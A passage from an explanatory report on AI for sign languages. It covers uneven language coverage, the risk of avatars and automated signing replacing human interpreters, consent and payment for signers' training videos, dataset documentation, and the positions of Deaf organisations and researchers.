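Although this history involved loss, school also gave the children a shared language and other deaf people to use it with. Many of the children might otherwise have had only home sign. Signers have since adapted the shared language to local life.

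A school can also contribute to a language's disappearance. When deaf children from Martha's Vineyard went to the school in Hartford, they joined a larger community that shared a different language, and the island's sign language eventually disappeared. School was probably only one of the causes.

The best reason to doubt the prediction is that children at a deaf school sign with each other for years, while a phone's dictation feature works only for people who already know the language. Someone in Senegal who knows a local sign language and can write French is unlikely to learn ASL just to search the web.

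Tools that generate signing could have more influence, because people can learn from them. An education ministry with little money might use ready-made ASL lessons instead of paying Deaf teachers to make lessons in a local sign language. The World Federation's list includes no country in West Africa, so a local sign language there may have little legal protection against such a decision.

People might also change how they sign without switching languages. De Meulder notes that deaf people often adjust their signing so that interpreters can follow it, and expects them to do the same for AI. A Ghanaian signer whose language partly descends from ASL might find that a phone recognises some signs but not others, and start replacing the local ones. At first, this would affect only what the person signs to the phone, but the language would change if the replacements spread into conversation.

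There appears to be no published evidence that a school or community has changed its sign language because of an AI tool. Such evidence would be surprising, since Google's feature is less than four months old and available only in certain countries. The West African case shows that outside resources can change which language deaf children learn, but it doesn't show that a phone has the same effect as a school. To detect a change, researchers will need to compare recordings of how people sign now with recordings made several years later.

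Some survey respondents worried that technology could also push people away from signing altogether. One said young people should still be able to learn sign languages instead of having to rely on devices. Others thought hearing people would see less reason to learn them. If so, even the best-covered languages could suffer, because deaf people might have excellent translation apps but fewer people to sign with.

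### Automated signing in place of interpreters

In the third argument, a language's signers may suffer because technology supports it.

1. Interpreters are often scarce or expensive, so institutions have a reason to look for alternatives. (Documented)
2. Companies sell automated signing in a few well-covered languages. (Documented)
3. Institutions will use it in situations where deaf people need an interpreter. (Predicted, with some anecdotal evidence about similar tools)
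4. Some deaf people will get good interpreting while others get a worse automated service. (Predicted)

A British hospital can buy a digital signer for British Sign Language (BSL), but an Estonian hospital that wanted to replace its interpreters with automated Estonian signing would have great difficulty finding a product. Estonian patients are therefore less likely to lose interpreters to automated signing. However, a hospital can still offer automatic captions in the local spoken language instead, even if no software supports the sign language.

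Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which cost-cutting pushes some deaf people towards inadequate tools. Before automated signing, the same concern arose over video remote interpreting, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen instead of coming to the appointment. Deaf people objected to its use in hospitals because of unreliable connections, privacy concerns and the difficulty of establishing trust, but healthcare providers now consider it acceptable in some medical situations. De Meulder uses the term "slippery slope rights" for cases like this, in which a poor substitute gradually becomes an accepted way of providing access.

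People in the survey reported both good and bad experiences with remote interpreting. One person described a friend with cancer who had to watch an interpreter on a screen while in extreme pain. Another said that remote interpreting at doctors' offices saved time, since booking an in-person interpreter could delay an appointment. Remote interpreting can therefore improve access for a routine visit but reduce it for a very ill patient.

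The interpreters' union NUBSLI reports in *Who owns our access?* that British public bodies increasingly use competitive tenders to buy interpreting from large agencies that deliver it remotely. The union argues that access in BSL is essential public infrastructure. Its members' livelihoods depend on these contracts, so independent figures would also be useful. The report is evidence of how interpreting services can change, but these remote services still use human interpreters.

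There is much less evidence about AI. De Meulder has heard anecdotally that in some European countries, young deaf adults who use up their allotted interpreting hours are increasingly directed to speech-to-text software, including in education. In an imagined day in the life of a deaf person, De Meulder also describes a court that provides AI translation to someone who asked for an interpreter. The scene illustrates the fear but is not evidence that this has happened. There appear to be no published figures on how many institutions have replaced interpreters with automated signing.

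Laws meant to improve access can add to the pressure to use signing avatars. The European Accessibility Act, in force since June 2025, requires broadcasters and other organisations to make their services accessible. De Meulder reports that developers often cite this duty and a shortage of interpreters to justify using avatars for live broadcasts, even though Deaf communities prefer human interpreters. The shortage varies by country. Germany has too few interpreters and Sweden faces a wave of retirements, but Finland's market is saturated and interpreters there worry about finding enough work.

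#### Would some deaf people prefer the machine?

Where no interpreter is available, an imperfect tool may well be better than nothing. Most deaf people worldwide have limited access to interpreters, and one survey respondent complained that interpreters charged too much and often weren't available when needed. Banning automated signing might remove the only option these people have without giving them an interpreter.

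Some deaf people who can get an interpreter would rather not have one. De Meulder, who is deaf, describes another deaf professional who had reliable access to interpreters but was tired of the logistics, the attitudes and the loss of privacy, and hoped that AI would make interpreters unnecessary. De Meulder also quotes the deaf writers Hall, Brick and Millios, who say that deaf people would do without interpreters if they could. A patient may not want an interpreter to hear about a medical problem. Working with an interpreter also takes effort, such as explaining technical terms beforehand and keeping track of where to look.

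Defenders of interpreting services can reply that patients should decide whether to use an app or an interpreter. An app can make patients more independent if they choose it for privacy, but less independent if they arrive to find that the hospital has cancelled the interpreter and left them no choice.

Letting individuals choose doesn't fully solve the problem, because their choices affect each other. If deaf people who write well and own good phones stop booking interpreters, a government may use their example to cut the service for everyone. The professional De Meulder describes was aware of this risk and said that expressing such a hope publicly would "cause a storm". A guaranteed right to an interpreter on request would reduce the risk, provided officials couldn't refuse one because an automated tool was available.

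Interviews with deaf users in Europe, summarised by De Meulder, suggest that many are more willing to use AI for short, one-way or spontaneous communication with little at stake, but prefer an interpreter when communication is long, two-way or could have serious consequences. Google limits its current feature to low-stakes communication, which fits this preference. But De Meulder notes that other developers are already working on tools for healthcare and emergency services.

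The third premise is a plausible prediction, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. Public bodies could start testing it now by publishing how many interpreters they book, how many requests they refuse and what they offer instead. A rise in refusals after a hospital bought automated signing would be much better evidence than anecdotes.

### Signers' videos without a product in return

The last argument concerns people whose signing helps to train a model they can't use.

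1. Developers train models on video from many sign languages. (Documented)
2. Signers of most of those languages can't use the resulting products. (Documented)
3. Their videos improve the products or otherwise benefit the developers. (Partly documented)
4. It is unfair to benefit from people's signing without their agreement or a reasonable return. (A moral claim)

Signers' data can be used to train a product that doesn't support their language. The clearest example is SL2T, Google's translation model, because about three quarters of its training data is in sign languages that its public features don't accept. If training on many languages improved its ASL translation, signers of the other languages helped build a product that they can't use in their own languages.

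But data from those other languages may have contributed little to the ASL feature. In the 2024 translation experiments, adding video in other sign languages barely changed the ASL score but considerably improved results for Swiss French Sign Language. SL2T has far more data, so the effect could be different. If the earlier pattern holds, the smaller languages gain most from sharing a model, and releasing it for them would give their signers much in return for the data supposedly extracted from them.

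Developers can also argue that they have to collect data in a language before they can build a product for it. Some delay between collection and release is therefore reasonable, but an indefinite one is harder to defend. Google DeepMind says that it collected data with Deaf partners and that more languages will follow. Without names or dates for the next languages, signers can't tell whether they will benefit later or not at all.

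Even a free product would not settle whether the signers agreed. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list four requirements from earlier work on data ethics:

- Developers should explain the project and ask for consent in the person's own sign language.
- They should set clear limits on reusing the data, especially before an open release.
- They should state whether anyone may use a person's face, body or signing style to create a realistic avatar.
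- They should pay contributors fairly and share the benefits.

Existing datasets vary widely on consent. The signers in AzSLD agreed to take part, but nobody asked those in JWSign. A person who publicly posts a video for other deaf people to watch hasn't necessarily agreed to its use in training a commercial model. The problem may be greater in a small community, where viewers are more likely to recognise the signer.

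In the survey, 81% of the 21 deaf respondents were concerned about hearing people making money from sign language technology, compared with 33% of the nine hearing respondents. This concern applies as much to ASL as to smaller languages, since companies can profit unfairly from signers of either. Uneven coverage adds another problem, because signers of unsupported languages may receive neither payment nor a product.

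The argument is a poor reason to leave small languages out of training data altogether. Excluding them would protect their signers from one kind of unfairness but make it harder to give them access later. Developers can give something back before they have a finished translator. For example, they could pay Deaf annotators and return the community's recordings with translations that teachers can use. This would be valuable even if the language never had enough data for a phone feature.

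## What have Deaf organisations and researchers asked for?

Deaf organisations and researchers want Deaf people to lead work on sign language technology, and they want signers to control what happens to their recordings. Most also want a guarantee that human interpreters will remain available. They have rarely asked developers to stop working on the technology. They disagree on several practical points, such as whose signing developers should collect and whether an avatar could safely deliver an emergency warning.

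### Questions about datasets

*The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, 2021) divides the ethical problems of sign language data into seven areas. FATE stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The areas are what a dataset contains, how its contents affect a model's performance, what applications it makes possible, who owns the data, who may have access to it, how developers collect it, and who is responsible for explaining all this to the people affected. Four of the paper's nine authors are deaf and five are hearing.

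Bragg and colleagues deliberately left these questions open, and some are hard to answer. For instance, a university may own the recordings it makes, but the people in them also have a claim, and deaf people as a group might claim a say over data in their language. The paper also gives reasons to move quickly, because deaf people could fall further behind as speech recognition and text translation spread, and to be careful, because signers often don't trust or adopt technology developed without deaf communities.

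Five years later, developers still only partly answer even the simplest question, which is what a dataset contains. Ni and colleagues checked how many published datasets come with clear documentation of four things.

| What the developers document clearly | Single signs (54 datasets) | Continuous signing (34 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording conditions | 36 | 23 |
| Who the signers are | 10 | 9 |
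| Instructions given to annotators | 4 | 2 |
| How often annotators agreed with each other | 3 | 0 |

Many of the other datasets include some information about the signers, such as their number, but too little to show whom the data represents. Developers usually describe the recording conditions much better than they describe the signers. In a separate count, only 10 of 108 datasets had any record of the signers' preferred hand.

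### A Deaf-led review of 101 papers

In the same year as the FATE paper, Kayo Yin and colleagues called for research to include Deaf collaborators. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, agree that collaboration is essential but argue that it is not enough. All five authors are deaf or hard of hearing. They deliberately worked without hearing co-authors, because deaf researchers have to watch what they say when telling hearing colleagues that they may be contributing to bias.

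They searched for papers from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the term "sign language" on a website where computer scientists share their work, and found 222. They kept those about systems that take signing as input, which excluded avatars and other production systems. Two of them judged each abstract, and a third settled disagreements, which left 137 papers. They then removed 26 from 2021 and 2022 that had never been formally published, and later another ten that turned out not to meet the criteria, leaving 101.

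For each of the remaining 101 papers, two people recorded the datasets, the model's inputs and outputs, and any earlier models it was built on. They also read the abstract and introduction to find out why the researchers did the work. Again, a third person resolved disagreements.

| What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers motivated mainly by communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society | 64 of 101 |
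| Public datasets that don't specify the signers' qualifications | 12 of 43 |
| Public datasets with only interpreters | 3 of 43 |
| Papers on continuous signing that use those three interpreter datasets | 41 of 60 |
| Papers that use glosses | 51 of 101 |
| Papers that use pose landmarks | 34 of 101 |
| Image-based models pretrained only on material without sign language | 24 of 59 |

Desai and colleagues object to how most of the 64 papers describe the communication barriers deaf people face. Many of the papers imply that deaf and hearing people lack a common language, when often both know the local written language but the deaf person can't hear it spoken. Some present deaf people as isolated and needing technology to rescue them, and overlook the ways they already deal with hearing society.

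They also think the emphasis on translation leaves too little room for other research. For example, a few papers use models to annotate the handshapes and movements that make up signs, or to predict how closely a sign resembles its meaning. Such tools could help linguists study sign languages in their own right. Still, 57% of deaf respondents in the global survey described earlier considered translation a benefit.

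#### How labels and recording rules shape a language

The review's examples from American Sign Language (ASL) show how technical choices can misrepresent even a well-covered language. The WLASL dataset, which combines labels from several online sources, uses the label PRESENT for two different signs, one meaning a gift and the other meaning the current time. It also has separate labels, DORM and DORMITORY, for the same sign, so a model that recognises the sign correctly could be marked wrong for choosing the other English label.

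Rules about who may contribute, and how, can also remove variation. For ASL Citizen, contributors copied a sign from a model video instead of giving their own sign for the concept. Sem-Lex, another ASL dataset, recruited signers of different races but discarded any sign missing from a fixed list. Existing dictionaries favour the signing of white people, so the dataset might include Black signers but leave out signs particular to Black ASL.

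Models can then carry these problems over to other languages. Of the 18 image-based models pretrained on signing, 16 were trained on either ASL or British Sign Language (BSL). Desai and colleagues found no paper that measured the biases this might introduce. In a new language, a model might get worse at signs that look unlike anything in ASL even as its average score improves.

#### From taking part to leading

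Desai and colleagues attribute these patterns largely to hearing, non-signing researchers choosing what is convenient or what seems important to them. The review shows that these choices are common, but it doesn't compare projects led by deaf and hearing people, so it can't establish how much Deaf leadership would change them. Two of the reviewers worked on ASL Citizen, and they acknowledge that being deaf doesn't prevent them from contributing to the same biases. Their best argument is that the people whose language is at stake have the better claim to decide on difficult compromises, such as whether to favour natural signing or tidy labels.

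Adding one Deaf person to every project would not achieve this. In the reviewers' experience, teams often invite Deaf researchers only after choosing the idea, or even when writing up the results. Projects also far outnumber Deaf researchers, who may feel that refusing an invitation harms their community.

Desai and colleagues therefore ask hearing researchers to give up some control. Hearing researchers could let Deaf colleagues set the agenda and represent the work in public, and could themselves arrange accessibility or help train new Deaf researchers. Desai and colleagues also ask everyone in the field to state how their background affects their research. They warn that under their proposal, leadership could go to the Deaf people who already have the most influence, and say that their own education and literacy may make them unrepresentative.

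### De Meulder's argument about linguistic rights

De Meulder, one of the five reviewers, developed the political side of this argument in 2025. Governments in many wealthy countries have treated access for deaf people mainly as supplying interpreters, and developers now present AI as a substitute for those interpreters. De Meulder expects rights to erode through small changes in budgets and services that people may not notice until they are hard to reverse.

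De Meulder also objects to using interpreters as the standard for AI. Deaf people already adapt their signing to interpreters, and they could have to adapt again to a system trained on interpreters and judged against them. De Meulder wants technology to support the ways deaf people themselves combine signing and writing.

This argument is hard to make in public because developers can use criticism of interpreting to promote their products. De Meulder has written about the limits of interpreting as a quick route to inclusion, and developers now cite that work as a reason to build sign language AI.

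There is little evidence that rights are already eroding (see the previous section), but De Meulder's criticism of who leads research is easier to check. SignGPT, a British project announced in January 2025 with £8.45 million in funding, aims to translate between English and BSL and to build the world's largest sign language dataset. All its principal investigators are hearing academics, and its data includes interpreted BSL. De Meulder says that "co-creation" with deaf people often amounts to testing a product or collecting data for it, and sometimes serves mainly to win funding.

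De Meulder still accepts that AI could relieve pressure on interpreting services and give deaf people more options, provided they can choose when to use it.

### Where the organisations differ

In March 2018, the World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) and WASLI, the international association of sign language interpreters, issued a joint statement on signing avatars. WFD and WASLI (2018) were concerned about how public authorities decided where to use avatars, and cautioned against replacing human signers with them, citing the difference in linguistic quality. But they also saw "real potential" for wider use of avatars.

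The 2018 objection to avatars rested largely on quality, so it would lose much of its force if avatars became as good as people. In its later *WFD input to the Human Rights Council report*, the World Federation of the Deaf puts more weight on rights, saying that new technology can't be an excuse for failing to provide qualified interpreters. The federation also considers digital technology valuable for teaching deaf children in both a sign language and a written one.

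#### The British Deaf Association

The British Deaf Association (2025) says in its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence, British Sign Language and the British Deaf Association* that it is neither for nor against the technology. It thinks automated BSL could greatly increase the number of government and company websites that deaf people can use in their own language. It also says that translation from English into BSL appears to work in narrow settings such as train station displays.

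The association treats recorded translation and live interpreting as separate problems. Someone can check a recorded translation before publishing it, but live interpreting leaves little time for checking. Human interpreters can stop and ask what a person meant. One deaf contributor wondered whether an AI interpreter could answer a question about its own work. Another thought AI might offer more confidentiality, since no human interpreter would be present.

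The British Deaf Association also questions why companies began with translation from English into BSL, which lets a deaf person watch an automated announcement but not sign a reply. It thinks this choice reflects a belief that deaf people mainly need to receive messages from the hearing majority.

The association's most direct concern about coverage is that companies might save money by supporting fewer languages, which could make ASL or International Sign dominant at the expense of BSL. It relies partly on an investment firm's prediction that AI will eliminate all but a few languages by the end of the century, which is weak evidence. But companies do have a financial incentive to support fewer languages, and Google's sign-to-text feature still supports only ASL.

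#### The European Union of the Deaf and its members

The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) commissioned a much more detailed set of demands. *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025) presents a 14-point framework for developers and 11 principles for a wider audience. The company Signly sponsored the work, but the opinions are those of the author and the EUD. Venade recommends that governments make human interpreters compulsory in education, justice and health, even where automated signing is available, and that they support technology for regional sign languages and others that the market neglects.

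Venade proposes a new field of "Deaf Digital Law" to protect signers' data and their right to choose between technologies. Linguists at Gallaudet University put more emphasis on existing rules. They follow the linguist Emily Bender in preferring the word "automation" to "AI", because it makes clear that many familiar laws and ethical principles already apply. A country could do both by enforcing its current privacy law while writing new rules for avatars that copy a real person.

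The national associations that contributed to Venade's volume disagree about some uses of signing avatars. The Irish Deaf Society thinks avatars could help with standard announcements in hospitals and transport, and with emergency alerts, if developers work with Deaf people under strict rules. The Italian Association of the Deaf considers today's avatars unsuitable for emergency communication. Alerts made of sentences that deaf experts have checked in advance might satisfy both associations, but live instructions during a flood would be much riskier.

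The Italian association also says that officials and companies keep offering it finished avatar systems. It would like these officials and companies to explore Deaf-led apps and tools for writing, teaching and work. It supports the recent report by the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology, a US group, and the joint position of WFD and WASLI.

#### Whose signing should developers collect?

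Venade's 11 principles include an unusually strict rule that developers should record deaf native signers and never train sign language AI on interpreters. This would avoid the distortions of interpreted television, but it would also rule out a great deal of data. Developers would lose the 1,467 hours of BOBSL, the largest BSL dataset. If developers in Latin America followed the same rule, they could lose most of the 270 hours of Peruvian Sign Language that researchers recently assembled from broadcasts.

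Taken literally, the rule might also exclude deaf interpreters who have signed all their lives. The limit to native signers also conflicts with the 2024 review, in which Desai and colleagues warn that a dataset restricted to people who signed in early childhood could produce technology that works poorly for many everyday users. They note that 95% of deaf children are born to hearing families, and many of them learn to sign late or not at all.

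A more flexible rule would let developers use interpreted video for some purposes if they labelled it clearly, then tested the model with deaf people who have different language histories. This would keep more data available for low-resource languages, though it wouldn't satisfy those who object to interpreter data in principle.

### Consent, payment and control over reuse

A consent form protects signers only if they understand it. The Italian association reports that many deaf people struggle to read privacy policies and terms of use, so they may agree to things they haven't fully understood. A developer could instead explain the project in the person's sign language, answer questions and record their decision on video. Venade requires separate written permission before anyone creates an avatar from a signer's face or signing style. Some people would need that document explained in sign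 language too.

Under Venade's rules, permission covers only the stated purpose. A person who agreed to appear in a dictionary would have to agree again before a company used the same video to train a hospital avatar. The rule gives signers control, but it is hard to reconcile with open datasets. AzSLD, the Azerbaijani dataset, has an open licence, so researchers in other countries can build on it without asking the signers again.

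Withdrawing consent is even harder. Venade says signers should be able to revoke it fully, and that developers should delete or anonymise data on request where technically feasible. A developer can remove a video from its own collection, but other teams may already have copies. Removing the video's influence on a trained model also requires retraining the model without it.

The pose landmarks made from YouTube-SL-25, which include the coordinates of signers' hands and faces, remain available after the videos are deleted. Someone who deleted a video to stop others from using it may not know this. To respect that decision, the maintainers would have to check regularly for deleted videos and remove the matching landmarks.

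#### Who should receive the money?

Deaf organisations have suggested several ways to share the benefits. Venade wants developers to pay signers according to how long they use the data, on what scale and for what purpose. The Irish Deaf Society says revenue from avatars should benefit the wider Deaf community as well as the people whose signing or likeness the avatars use.

The British Deaf Association asks whether companies could give a percentage of their turnover to projects that protect and promote BSL. Companies could also pay for hearing families to learn BSL, or help deaf BSL teachers qualify to work in schools. The association accepts that no community fully owns its language in law, but believes deaf people have moral authority over BSL.

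A community fund would be most useful where thousands of people contributed and developers can't trace them all, as with video from the web. It would not replace consent, and it would raise little for small sign languages whose products earn almost nothing. Signers of those languages would benefit more from payment at the time of recording, or from a fund that shares money across languages. A company that uses Icelandic signing to improve an ASL product could pay Icelandic signers through such a fund before it has an Icelandic product to sell.

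### The 24-field datasheet

A datasheet is a standard form that describes a dataset, so users don't have to search for or guess basic facts. Ni and colleagues propose one with 24 fields. They also advise developers to record signers' age, gender, region, dialect and preferred hand, and aim for balance between groups. Developers could then report a model's accuracy for each group.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that no Deaf community or group of signers had reviewed the datasheet when they published it in 2026. They call it an evolving framework and plan an open call for comments and a public record of changes. Commenters will be able to use a template on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. That suits engineers but could discourage signers who don't use the site or write English easily. Accepting comments in sign language and meeting with Deaf associations would probably reach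 more of them.

Deaf reviewers might change which questions are on the form as well as how they are asked. A computer scientist may want the exact age and home town of every signer. In a village with 50 signers, those details could identify someone even after software has removed their face from the video. Reviewers might also ask who can approve a new use of the data, or whether the community has received copies of its own recordings.

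The datasheet could make gaps in coverage much easier to see. It would not give Deaf people control over a dataset, because a developer could collect the videos without asking anyone and still fill in every field accurately.

### More languages soon, or Deaf leadership first?

Few of these organisations and researchers oppose wider coverage, but they differ over what should happen before developers add another language. The case for moving quickly is strongest for deaf people who have few interpreters and struggle with the local written language, because even an imperfect tool for simple messages could help them now. Delay also gives ASL more time to gain better products and more users. If the British Deaf Association is right to fear that one sign language will dominate, good tools in other sign languages may help prevent that.

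A strict requirement for Deaf leadership could also be unfair. Countries where deaf people have had little access to higher education are likely to have the fewest Deaf AI researchers, so their sign languages might wait longest for technology because of an exclusion that deaf people there did not cause. Desai and colleagues expect that Deaf researchers may remain a minority in the field, and they don't want every project to depend on having a Deaf researcher.

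Those who want leadership and consent settled first can reply that early decisions are hard to undo. Researchers adopted a few datasets of interpreted signing because they were available, and those datasets became the standard tests. Once a company releases an avatar, a hospital may sign a contract for it before anyone has checked whether patients understand the avatar. Frankie Picron, director of the European Union of the Deaf, says that even a large investment will be wasted if Deaf communities don't accept the result.

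A small community may also have the most influence before it hands over its recordings, when it can still insist on payment or refuse a use it considers harmful. A Deaf association needs to know what to ask in such negotiations. According to the World Federation of the Deaf's *Addressing the challenges and opportunities presented by AI*, De Meulder gave participants at its 2025 conference a checklist for judging projects. It covers who owns the data, how the community takes part, how open the developers are and how well the system works in practice.

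For new recordings, the two sides can mostly be reconciled. A team can agree a purpose, payment and rules for reuse with a local Deaf association without waiting for Deaf researchers to lead the whole field. Those talks might delay filming by some months, but they could also prevent the team from collecting sentences that nobody needs. Leadership requires more than consultation, though. Google has a Deaf advisory committee, but a committee that only advises can't decide which language to support next or stop a release.

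The conflict is much harder to avoid with video that already exists. JWSign, the Bible dataset, has about 280 hours in 19 African sign languages, and its compilers did not ask the signers for permission. Keeping the dataset available leaves the signers without a choice, but removing it until every signer agreed would take away the largest source of translation data for many of those languages. The compilers could start by asking the studios to contact the signers they filmed, and by removing the videos of anyone who objects.
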